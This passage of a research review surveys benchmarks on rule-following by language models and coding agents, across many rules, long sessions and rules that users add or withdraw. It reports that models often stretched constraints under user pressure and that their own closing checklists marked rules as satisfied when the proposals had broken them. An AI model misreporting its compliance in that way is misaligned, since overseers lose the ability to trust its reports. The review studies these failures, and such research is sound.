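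Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent because the correlation between failures on two rules averaged only 0.067, where 0 means no association. That description fits pairs of rules better than whole tasks. If failures were independent, the average per-rule success rate in eight-rule tasks would imply that agents follow all eight rules less than 0.1% of the time (0.407⁸), but the observed rate was 5.7%. A few strong models probably account for much of this difference, since they produced most of the successes. Even a weak tendency for rules to fail together can also add up over the 28 pairs among eight rules.

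How much an added rule lowers compliance with each rule depends heavily on the model. For Claude 4.7 Opus, an added rule lowered the per-rule pass rate by 2.3% of its previous value, compared with 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek figure may be partly an artefact of how responses were checked. Models had to mark where their answer began and ended, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the marks, and the programs then checked the entire response.

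### Newer models on LIFT-Bench

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that strong models are less affected by having many rules, and it reports scores for more recent models. Its benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 tasks with up to 80 rules each. The model drafts a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, and most rules each apply to a single named section. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for instance, the history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times.

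This design let the researchers keep the number of rules in one section fixed while adding rules to the rest of the document. Each time they increased the number of rules elsewhere, the section's score fell by about 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model. For the strongest models, rules about one part of a document barely affect performance on the rest, so the main drawback of adding rules is that each one is another chance to fail.

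The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Model | Rules tied to sections | Rules on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

These scores are weighted averages of rules followed, not the share of documents that followed every rule. Following the outline counts for 10% and the other rules for 90%. If a document had 40 equally weighted rules, a score of 0.95 would mean the model broke two, and a measure that required following every rule would count the document as a failure.

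Every model in the table except GPT-5 nano did worse when rules applied to the whole document, even though those tasks had far fewer rules. Goldstein and colleagues caution that the difficulty of the two kinds of task is not directly comparable. IFHierBench found that scores fell when rules applied to nested parts of a response, which seems to conflict with the results in the table, but it passes only responses that follow every rule, while LIFT-Bench gives partial credit.

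Newer models do not always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly below GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5 scores below Claude Opus 4.8. Small differences may not mean much, because the judge, Gemma 4 31B, matched human verdicts only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). The published results of LIFT-Bench, ComplexIF and Vasileva's test do not include Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. It is therefore uncertain how well the strongest models of December 2026 handle many rules, but older scores probably understate their ability.

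### What reasoning gains and costs

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Xu and colleagues varied the reasoning setting on three open-weight models to measure how this affects compliance with rules checked by a program.

| Model and setting | All-rules pass rate | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning off | 16.0% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 28.0% | 5,300–6,100 |
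| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning off | 22.3% | about 700 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning on | 37.6% | 5,300–6,100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low effort | 12.7% | 767 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, medium effort | 16.5% | 1,217 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 23.1% | 4,088 |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B by about 15 points, roughly twice the gain from increasing the size of Qwen3.5 from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. It also made responses about eight times as long. An agent calls its model many times in one task, so the same increase at every step would add considerable cost and delay.

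In the main comparison, the Claude and Gemini models ran with reasoning on, while the Qwen and Gemma models ran with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored 37.6%, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5%. Much of the apparent gap between closed and open-weight models may therefore come from this difference in settings.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the rules and check its draft. Planning alone may not help, because Vasileva found that asking models to plan before writing did not raise the number of rules they could follow at once. Checking a draft or making five attempts raised it by only one or two rules.

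Reasoning can also fail to produce an answer. With the randomness of its word choice set to zero, Qwen3.5 9B repeated itself until it ran out of tokens on 72.9% of tasks. Its developer's recommended settings cut this to 2.1%.

### Agents with long checklists

All these tests grade a piece of writing, but an agent also has to follow rules about which tools it uses, in what order, and what it does with the results. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 217 coding tasks in three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Each task has an average of 32.7 yes/no checks, which cover every source of instructions, including system prompts, project files, skills, tool definitions and the user's messages. The curators removed conflicts between these sources, so in principle an agent could pass every check.

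To write the checks, the researchers ran a GPT-5.1 agent 16 times on each task. GPT-5.1 then read the records of these runs, proposed checks and merged them into one list, which people and an LLM reviewed. This method can reveal rules that the user never sees, such as reminders that the harness adds during a run. It could also favour agents that work like the GPT-5.1 agent. In a human audit, Ding and colleagues found that over 95% of the sampled checks were clear, rested on explicit evidence and did not duplicate or contradict others. About 79% of all checks concern formats, styles and policies, and only 12.5% test whether the agent wrote the required code.

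Three LLM judges graded the full record of each run, leaving out any check whose condition never arose. Averaged over the judges, the results for six of the eight models were:

| Model | Per-check pass rate | All-checks pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% |
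| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

The best and worst models are only six points apart on single checks, but the best passes every check almost three times as often as the worst. An operator who saw only the single-check scores in the first column might think the models were interchangeable.

The compounding formula greatly underestimates the pass rate here. For Claude Opus 4.5, it predicts that 0.856^32.7 ≈ 0.6% of runs would pass every check, but 28.1% did. The formula would give about that result if each task had only eight independent checks. Some checks never applied, which lowers the effective number. Others probably depend on the same action, so an agent that never opens a skill file would fail every check on that skill. An agent's rules are often related in this way, so counting them can overstate how many separate chances it has to fail.

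However, judge errors add up over so many checks, so the true rates of passing every check may be somewhat higher than the measured ones.

Scores also varied between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 40.2% of runs in Droid, 28.4% in Claude Code and 20.0% in Kilo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in Claude Code, at 16.7%, and 4.4% in Kilo. The overall averages are close to the Claude Code scores, which suggests that most tasks ran in that harness. The differences between harnesses may therefore partly reflect different tasks.

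Some models were particularly weak at following skill instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on these in 58.5% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12.3%. Models did better on instructions in memory files, which store preferences and progress from earlier work.

### Earlier results from AgentIF

In 2025, AgentIF already showed a large gap between following single rules and following every rule in an instruction. Its instructions average 11.9 rules each. Qi and colleagues found that the best model on individual rules, o1-mini, followed 59.8% of them, while the best model on whole instructions, QwQ-32B, followed every rule in only 27.2% of them. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but followed only 58.5% of the rules in AgentIF. All these models are now far behind the best ones, so the figures are mainly useful as a record of where models first had trouble with agent instructions.

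Pass rates depended heavily on the form of the rule. o1-mini passed 59.8% of the time on rules stated plainly, 80.8% on rules it had to infer from examples, and 37.5% on conditional rules, such as one that applies only if the output exceeds 100 words. Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, removed the conditions and asked again for the same behaviour. If a model now complied, they concluded that it had misjudged the condition the first time. Such misjudgments accounted for more than 30% of the failures. The email agent's summary rule is also conditional, because the agent must first recognise that a message is about the budget.

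About a quarter of the instructions also contained rules about other rules, such as following only the first item in a list. The models did worst on rules like this one, which select what to follow. When instructions were longer than 6,000 words, every model's all-rules pass rate was close to zero.

### Structural rules in software projects

Rules can also make the main task harder, even when the agent tries to follow them. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had coding agents build the server side of a web application from scratch. The application always had to do the same things, and 291 automated tests checked its behaviour. The researchers varied only the rules about its internal structure:

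- **Architecture:** the agent must divide the code into four layers, with each layer depending only on those below it.
- **Database:** the agent must use a particular database system.
- **Data access:** the agent must go through a specified object-relational mapper, a library that translates between program objects and database tables.

Every task also named a web framework, the basic toolkit for the application. With only the framework specified, eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the behaviour tests. When all three structural rules applied, their pass rate fell by 30 points on average. The fall ranged from about 14 points for GPT-5-mini to 45 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, both in the OpenHands harness.

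This score counts working features, not rules followed, so it measures how much the rules impair the rest of the work. Dente and colleagues also report a stricter score, which requires a run to pass every behaviour test and obey every structural rule. GPT-5.2 achieved this in 58.3% of runs with no structural rules, 33.3% with one, none with two and 25.0% with all three. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, but the rise between two rules and three suggests that the particular rules matter as well as their number.

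The most common root cause was faulty data handling, such as badly composed database queries, which accounted for about 45% of the logic errors. So many agents did what the rule required and still failed. A test that checked only whether the agent used the specified library would have counted some of these broken applications as successes.

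## Keeping rules in force over many turns

In the email example, the user states the approval rule only in the first message, but the agent should still ask for approval at turn 40.

Long sessions contain more breaches than short ones even if the agent never gets worse, because a small constant risk at every turn adds up. An agent's rule-following decays only if the risk per turn rises. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate interactive stories without contradicting established facts or plot rules, while a simulated player tried to provoke contradictions. GPT-5.2, the best of them, got through 20 turns without a detected conflict in 42% of stories. A constant risk of about 4.2% per turn would give the same figure (0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42), so this result is not evidence of decay, which can only be detected by scoring each turn.

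### Fifty turns in SEQUOR

*SEQUOR* provides such scores. An LLM extracted its rules from a public collection of real chats from 2023. The researchers kept 1,446 rules that apply to many kinds of task and that models don't follow by default, such as a word limit. The simulated users are 200 invented people, each with 50 questions that might come up in their day. *SEQUOR* uses each person's questions with seven schedules for introducing rules, which gives 1,400 conversations. The user states each rule once, and the model has to follow it until the user replaces it.

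Per-turn accuracy, which counts a response only if it follows every rule in force, fell by these amounts from turn 1 to turn 50:

| How the user gives the rules | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more added one by one | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

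These are probably percentage points, since the researchers plot them as changes in accuracy.

The models in this average are fairly weak. Ten of the 11 are open-weight, including small ones such as Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best model overall, and with one rule it lost less than half as much as the average. It still finished below 60% with three rules, whether they came together or one by one.

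The 63% overstates decay because those conversations begin with one rule and end with three. Even a model with perfect memory would lose accuracy when the second and third rules arrived, and accuracy did drop noticeably at those turns. A fairer comparison is with conversations that had three rules from the start, counting only the turns when both have three in force. On those turns, accuracy was lower where the rules had arrived one by one.

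The age of the rules cannot explain this. When the user adds a rule every five turns, the rules are ten, five and zero turns old at turn 11, while rules given together at the start are all ten turns old. SEQUOR suggests that models have trouble retaining earlier rules or working out how the rules fit together. The model may also imitate its earlier replies, which it wrote before the user added the new rule. SEQUOR does not test either explanation.

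### Why ComplexIF found no decline

Xu and colleagues looked for the same effect in ComplexIF's program-checked tasks. They compared conversations of different lengths, from four to ten turns, and rules given in the opening message with rules given just before the final response. The per-rule pass rate, averaged over 14 models and adjusted for rule type, showed no trend in either comparison. They conclude that, in conversations of this length, models keep track of the rules and the difficulty comes from satisfying several at once.

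ComplexIF and *SEQUOR* disagree partly because ComplexIF's conversations are shorter, stopping at turn 10. But accuracy in SEQUOR must also have fallen within spans of five and ten turns, because it jumped back to about its first-turn level each time the user replaced a rule with a new one. This recovery also suggests that a long conversation does not in itself stop a model from following a new rule.

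Weaker models account for part of SEQUOR's average decline, as the smaller losses of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite show. But they don't explain why SEQUOR found a decline and ComplexIF did not, because ComplexIF's average also includes small models, such as Qwen3.5 4B, and both papers tested GPT-OSS 120B.

A third difference is which model wrote the earlier replies. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own replies, so a response that breaks a rule stays in the conversation as an example. In ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the history. A history with fewer mistakes could help a weaker model keep following the rules. This is conjecture, because neither team tested the effect of changing only the model that wrote the earlier replies. The ComplexIF filter also checked only the final response, so the earlier replies may break rules too.

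SEQUOR's handling of long histories may also have lowered accuracy. When a conversation no longer fitted in a model's context window, SEQUOR used a sliding window that kept the recent turns and dropped the oldest. If the user stated a rule only in turn 1, the sliding window could remove it, and the model would then fail a rule that was no longer in its context. This cannot explain all of the decline, because average accuracy still fell by 27% with random additions and replacements, where the user had stated every rule in force within the previous 15 turns. Some of that fall may reflect a larger number of rules in force later on. How much the sliding window contributed to the 26% and 38% falls is unknown.

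ComplexIF's eight-attempt filter may also have hidden a decline in rule-following over longer conversations. If long conversations were harder, the filter would have removed more of them and left the easier ones. Xu and colleagues then evened out the number of conversations of each length, which would have hidden how many more long ones had been removed.

### Conversations that end after three failures

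Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, let the length of the conversation depend on the model. In their benchmark, EvolIF, a simulated user adds, changes and removes rules, switches topics and returns to old ones. The user gives up after three failed turns in a row, where a turn fails if the response breaks any current rule. Ten models each took part in 150 conversations. Four of them performed as follows:

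| Model | Turns before the user gave up | Fully correct turns | Longest correct streak | Correct turn after a failed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 27.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 19.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 19.1% |

GPT-5 also had the highest robustness score, 66.4%, which is the share of fully correct turns in a conversation, averaged over conversations.

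The failures clearly come in clusters. Over all its turns, GPT-5 succeeded 72.9% of the time. If each turn were independent, with success probability p = 0.729 and failure probability q = 0.271, the expected wait for three failures in a row would be

(1 − q³) / (p × q³) ≈ 68 turns

The conversations lasted 19 turns on average. The low recovery rates in the last column support the same conclusion, although the design lowers them somewhat by making every conversation end in failures.

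Clustering could mean that a model repeats its last mistake or that a difficult combination of rules stays in force for several turns. EvolIF does not separate these explanations. It also does not isolate the effect of length, because the rules become more complex as the conversation goes on. The number of conversations still running drops steeply around turns 4–5 and 11–12, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a shared limit on how much complexity models can handle. The drop around turn 4 partly reflects the design, since no conversation can end before its third turn.

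### Decline within a single turn

An agent can write thousands of lines of code after one user message, so a rule may have to last through many steps in a single turn. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) measured this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The project file contained an easy rule to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, and a program checked 16,050 functions. Without the file, agents wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so the comment's presence is good evidence that the rule had an effect.

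McMillan varied four features of the files. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the main project:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
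| A file with a contradicting rule | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

File length, contradiction, position and number of files had no detectable effect. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian comparison favored no effect by factors of about 10 and 19, respectively. For position and number of files, the study can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. A file much longer than 500 lines could still cause trouble.

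The agent's progress through the task had a larger effect. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. Odds are the chance of following the rule divided by the chance of breaking it, so this is not a fall of 5.6 percentage points. Suppose an agent starts with a 90% chance of following the rule:

- The starting odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.
- After 15 further functions, the odds are 9 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.8.
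- The chance of following the rule is then 3.8 / 4.8 ≈ 79%.

McMillan noticed this trend while analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs an independent replication. It is also uneven. Three of the five coding tasks produced enough functions per session to estimate a trend, and the estimates differ widely. The last column applies each one to an agent that starts at 90%, as if the rate of change were constant:

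| Task | Change in odds per function | Chance after 15 further functions |
|---|---|---|
| Add user login | None detectable | about 90% |
| Rework an existing sidebar | −4.5% | 82% |
| Build an analytics page | −16.9% | 36% |

The actual curves are not this smooth. For example, compliance on the login task dipped and then recovered. About two-thirds of the sessions with the rule had at least one miss, and in half of those sessions the first miss came by the fourth function. Some agents may therefore have failed to adopt the rule properly at the start, which is a different problem from gradual decay.

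Agents that missed a function still wrote the comment in 55% of later functions, so they had not lost the rule completely. Compliance also depended on the type of code. When agents built the analytics page, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward, while it stayed high in page and layout files. If the rule had faded evenly from the agent's memory, compliance would have fallen in all of these files.

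Compliance also trended downward with Claude Opus 4.6 and on a second, larger project. McMillan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, but those results are not comparable because the test used a newer version of Claude Code that turns on a different reasoning mode. Every session had only one user message, so the study shows how compliance changes over the agent's own steps but not what happens when a user keeps adding messages.

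### Drift in real coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 much longer Claude Code and Codex sessions donated by developers, each with 28 to 2,484 user turns. They mainly measured drift in manner. They copied the conversation at some point, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how far the reply kept the usual manner of an AI assistant, which tends to disclaim personal preferences. The researchers compared this score with the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

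On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real conversation than after filler. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.165 points lower. The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge, and for one pair of judges the combined result was indistinguishable from zero. The gap was already present a tenth of the way through a session and shrank slightly afterwards. Text from an unrelated real session shifted the models' manner by a similar amount. These last two findings suggest that models pick up a style from working material early on, rather than declining steadily as a session gets longer.

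A model can change its manner without breaking any rule, so these scores are weak evidence of whether it follows standing rules. Ding and colleagues tested compliance more directly by asking for one command with no introduction or formatting. On the representative session, the four Anthropic models tested broke this format more often after the real conversation than after filler. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, although several wrote far longer output. Unlike SEQUOR, which tests whether models keep following an old rule, this test gave a new instruction and so shows whether a long history interferes with following it.

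Newer models often had near-perfect scores on strict formats. In an extension from September 2026, the shift in manner was largest for Claude Opus 5 (1.20 points), smaller for Claude Fable 5.1, and close to zero for GPT-6. Models released within a few months of each other can therefore differ greatly in how much their manner shifts.

### Rules that models can repeat but do not follow

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models break old rules because they have forgotten them. Seven models wrote research proposals over six turns. Each brief contained five to eight firm rules, such as limits on resources, and a list of forbidden moves. In some conversations the user pressed for changes, such as a more novel design or an extra component, and in others the user only wrote "Continue." After each of the first five turns, Kruthof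 made a copy of the conversation and asked the model there to restate the rules.

The models restated them with 97.3% accuracy, yet many of the proposals did not comply. The table shows how often the final proposal stretched or broke at least one firm rule although the model had restated the rules correctly, in conversations with pressure:

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
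| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Both judges found that adherence fell under pressure, but they disagreed about how high it was. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that about nine in ten of these proposals stretched a rule without clearly violating it. Human raters found more than twice as many problems as Claude did on the items that both had labelled.

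The content of the later messages mattered more than their number. Claude Opus 4.6 scored two of the models at each turn. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's share of noncompliant proposals rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, and then only to 86.8% by turn 5. It did not jump this way with "Continue", and GPT-5.4 hardly changed in either case. The email agent could face similar pressure if the user kept asking for more persuasive replies, since each request would give it a reason to stretch a rule about tone or length.

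Asking the model to check itself would not have caught most of these problems. For five of the models, Kruthof examined 282 cases in which the final proposal departed from a rule. The model's own closing checklist included the rule in 229 of these cases, marked it as satisfied in 223, and never marked it as violated.

The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, and the brief was still in the prompt when the model restated it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can break rules it can still find and repeat, but not whether models lose track of rules in much longer sessions.

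### A different multi-turn failure

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (ICLR 2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues compared how well models complete a task when the user gives all the details at once and when the details arrive over several turns. Models did worse in the second case, an effect that is easy to confuse with decay. Kruthof describes the problem as models taking a wrong turn and failing to recover.

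Laban and colleagues measured a failure in which the model starts work with incomplete information and then holds on to a bad early guess. For example, an email agent might draft an invitation before it knows the date of a meeting, assume Monday, and leave parts of the draft unchanged when the user says Thursday. With a standing rule, the model has the complete rule from the moment the user states it but later stops following it. The agent might ask for approval before sending an email at turn 2, then send one without asking at turn 30. Asking the user for missing details could prevent the first failure but not the second.

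### Whether prohibitions decay faster

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. This would be worrying for agents, since many safety rules are prohibitions, including the email company's ban on outside recipients. Operators who monitored only the visible requirements could also easily miss the problem.

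In the experiment, an agent investigates a simulated software fault. At turn 2, it reads a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the form of its responses. The user then asks it to continue until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 and requests a detailed report, which a program checks. There were 4,416 trials with 12 models, but results for individual rules exist for only four. The table shows how often two of these models followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, with 30 trials per figure:

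| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|
| End with a fixed audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
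| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the decline comes from models breaking the ban on bullet points. Mistral Large 3 also used more code blocks, but both it and Qwen 3.5 nearly always followed several of the other prohibitions at turn 25. Qwen 3.5 often broke one of the requirements from the start. In Nemotron 120B, the third model with a reported decline, compliance with the bullet-point rule rose and fell without a steady trend. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decay, with two violations in 363 trials.

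The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that some models return to habits such as bullet points after many turns. The final request may encourage this, because a detailed report suits a list and a longer investigation gives the agent more to list. Other tests do not suggest that models are especially likely to break prohibitions. In Kruthof's experiment, models broke prohibitions less than any other type of rule, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. Jia and colleagues found that models did best on rules that simply required them to include or exclude particular content.

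Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing a server's name, but tested no security rules. A model might treat the two bans very differently, since its training may have taught it to protect confidential information.

### Attention and imitation as explanations

Attention is the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives each earlier part of its input as it writes. In attention-based explanations, a rule's share of this weight shrinks as other text accumulates, until the model reverts to its default behavior even though the rule is still in the prompt.

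Gamage offers two pieces of evidence for this. The amount of text in the conversation predicted failures, while the number of turns did not. Adding the definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, also tended to increase the share of trials with a broken rule.

A control experiment complicates the second result. Gamage replaced the cloud tools with bland monitoring tools for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Although their definitions were slightly longer, the monitoring tools accounted for only 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. At least for these two models, what the added text was about mattered more than its length. Gamage inferred the proposed mechanism from the models' behaviour and did not measure attention.

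In the best-known related study, *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long input. McMillan looked for the same effect of position on rule-following and did not find it. That is weak evidence against an attention-based account, because 250 lines is short by comparison and McMillan's study could have missed a small effect.

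SEQUOR's results fit the attention account reasonably well, since accuracy recovers when the user states a new rule near the end of the conversation. Kruthof's results do not rule it out, because a request to restate the rules directs the model to that part of the prompt, while a request for a more novel proposal does not.

Imitation could explain many of the same findings. Each time a model includes the incident number, it leaves an example to copy in its next response. Avoiding bullet points leaves no such example, but a single response that uses them gives the model a violation to copy. The model would then follow requirements more reliably over time and prohibitions less reliably, even if its attention to the policy never changed. Imitation would also help explain why failures cluster in EvolIF.

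Gamage considers this explanation but favours attention, partly because some models followed the requirements inconsistently at first. But Nemotron 120B's results without the extra tools look more like imitation. It followed the three requirements 37% to 57% of the time at turn 5 and 87% to 100% at turn 25, as one would expect if each success made the next more likely.

Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations and proposes replacing a model's earlier replies with ones that follow every rule, then testing the model late in the conversation. If compliance still fell with length, imitation of past mistakes could not be the cause. ComplexIF comes closest to this test because stronger models wrote most of the history. It found no decline, but it tested only ten turns. Running SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations once with the model's own replies and once with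 replies that follow every rule would show how much of the decline comes from the model's earlier mistakes.

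## Rules that users add, replace or withdraw

An agent that can recall every instruction may still make mistakes, because it also has to track which rules are in force. In the email example, the user withdraws the summary rule in the fifteenth message, but the approval rule from turn 1 still applies. The agent therefore can't handle the next budget email by simply obeying the newest message.

Yang (2026), in *When Instructions Change*, distinguishes two errors that an agent can make when users change the rules. Omission is breaking a rule that is still in force, such as sending a reply without approval. Residue is following a rule that no longer applies, such as opening a budget email with a summary at turn 16.

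Most scores detect only failures to follow current rules. The judge in *SEQUOR*, for example, checks each response only against the rules in force at that turn. If a user replaces "include rhymes" with "write two paragraphs", a response of two rhyming paragraphs still passes. Following the old rule lowers the score only when it prevents the model from following the new one.

### The instruction state machine

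Yang's method, StateIF, treats every rule as an object whose status can change during the conversation. Each object has eight fields, shown here for the approval rule at turn 10, when the user has just told the agent to send one reminder without asking:

| Field | What it records | Approval rule at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A label for the rule | 2 |
| Content | The text of the rule | Do nothing without approval |
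| Source | System, user or assistant | User |
| Origin | The turn in which the rule first appeared | 1 |
| Scope | The whole session, this turn, a set number of turns, or while a condition holds | Whole session |
| Status | One of six values | Superseded |
| By | The instruction that caused the latest change | "Send the reminder right away" |
| Condition | What activates the rule, if anything | None |

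The six statuses are:

- **Active:** the rule applies now.
- **Superseded:** another instruction has taken its place, for good or for a limited time.
- **Revoked:** the user has withdrawn it.
- **Expired:** its scope has ended.
- **Dormant:** its condition does not hold at the moment.
- **Conflict:** it lost to an instruction from a higher-ranking source.

A correct response follows every active rule and shows no trace of superseded, revoked or expired ones. Seven actions move rules between these statuses:

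| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add | A new rule becomes active |
| Override | A new rule supersedes an old one |
| Revoke | The rule becomes revoked, permanently |
| Except | An exception supersedes the rule for a limited time, then expires, and the rule becomes active again |
| Conditional | A new rule starts as dormant and is active whenever its condition holds |
| Reaffirm | Nothing changes |
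| Expire | The rule becomes expired |

Yang argues that ranking rules by priority could not replace these statuses, because a low-priority rule still applies when nothing competes with it. After turn 15, no other instruction covers how a budget email should open, so an agent that ranked the summary rule last would keep writing summaries.

### The email example turn by turn

The table shows how the state machine handles the email session, with one added request. In turn 12, the user asks the agent to copy an outside consultant into a reply, which the company forbids.

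| Turn | What the user says | Action | Company ban | Approval rule | Summary rule | Other instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do nothing without approval | Add | Active | Active | – | – |
| 6 | Start budget emails with a summary | Conditional | Active | Active | Dormant until there is a budget email | – |
| 10 | Send the reminder right away | Except | Active | Superseded | Dormant | Exception: active |
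| 11 | An unrelated request | None | Active | Active | Dormant | Exception: expired |
| 12 | Copy in the consultant | Add, but the request loses | Active | Active | Dormant | Request: conflict |
| 15 | Budget emails need no summary | Revoke | Active | Active | Revoked | – |

If the agent recorded the exception in turn 10 as a withdrawal of the approval rule, that rule would never apply again. In turn 12, the company ban takes precedence because it is in the system prompt, which has priority over the user's instructions.

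The example also shows a weakness in the design. Yang limits exceptions by turns, but the user's exception covers a single email. If the user also asked for a reply to a colleague in turn 10, the agent should still show the user that reply before sending it. An agent that can send many emails in one turn needs exceptions that end after a particular action.

### How to check a lapsed rule

A checker can detect that an agent is still following a rule that no longer applies only if doing so leaves visible evidence, such as a summary the user no longer wants. Obeying a withdrawn prohibition often leaves no such evidence. If the user bans exclamation marks and later lifts the ban, an email without any could mean that the agent still obeys the ban or that the email didn't need one.

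For this reason, Yang has an LLM sort rules by whether they require something to be present or absent, and leaves pure prohibitions out of the check. Prohibitions of this kind make up 37.8% of the lapsed entries in the StateIF data. Yang also doesn't count a response as an error if it satisfies both the old rule and the new one. For example, if the user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, a 400-word answer doesn't show which limit the model followed.

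The remaining lapsed rules reduce a response's score:

score = average score on active rules − 0.2 × (lapsed rules still followed / lapsed rules checked)

StateIF accepts a response as training data only if it scores above 0.95. A response that follows every active rule but also one lapsed rule scores 1 − 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.95 and fails if four rules have lapsed, but scores 0.96 and passes if five have. When many rules have lapsed, responses that still follow some of them can therefore enter the training data, although a response to the same message that followed fewer of them would rank higher.

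Other researchers chose rules that are easier to check after they lapse. In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) measured how often a model satisfies each kind of rule by accident and scored only those with a rate of 10% or less. Some prohibitions qualify, such as a ban on commas. Ordinary responses nearly always contain commas, so a response without any is good evidence that the model still obeys the ban after the user has lifted it. A ban on a single word such as "very" does not qualify, because about 95% of ordinary responses comply by accident.

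In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) had users demand an extra, empty function in a computer program, which a model would be unlikely to add unasked.

### How often models follow lapsed rules

In Zhu's test, the user set two, five or eight of these function rules and later withdrew one. Qwen3-8B, a small model, still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs with two rules, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight, occasionally beneath a comment stating that it had removed the function. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never made this mistake in about 600 programs each. The rules were nearly identical, so some of the small model's errors may have come from misidentifying which one the user had withdrawn.

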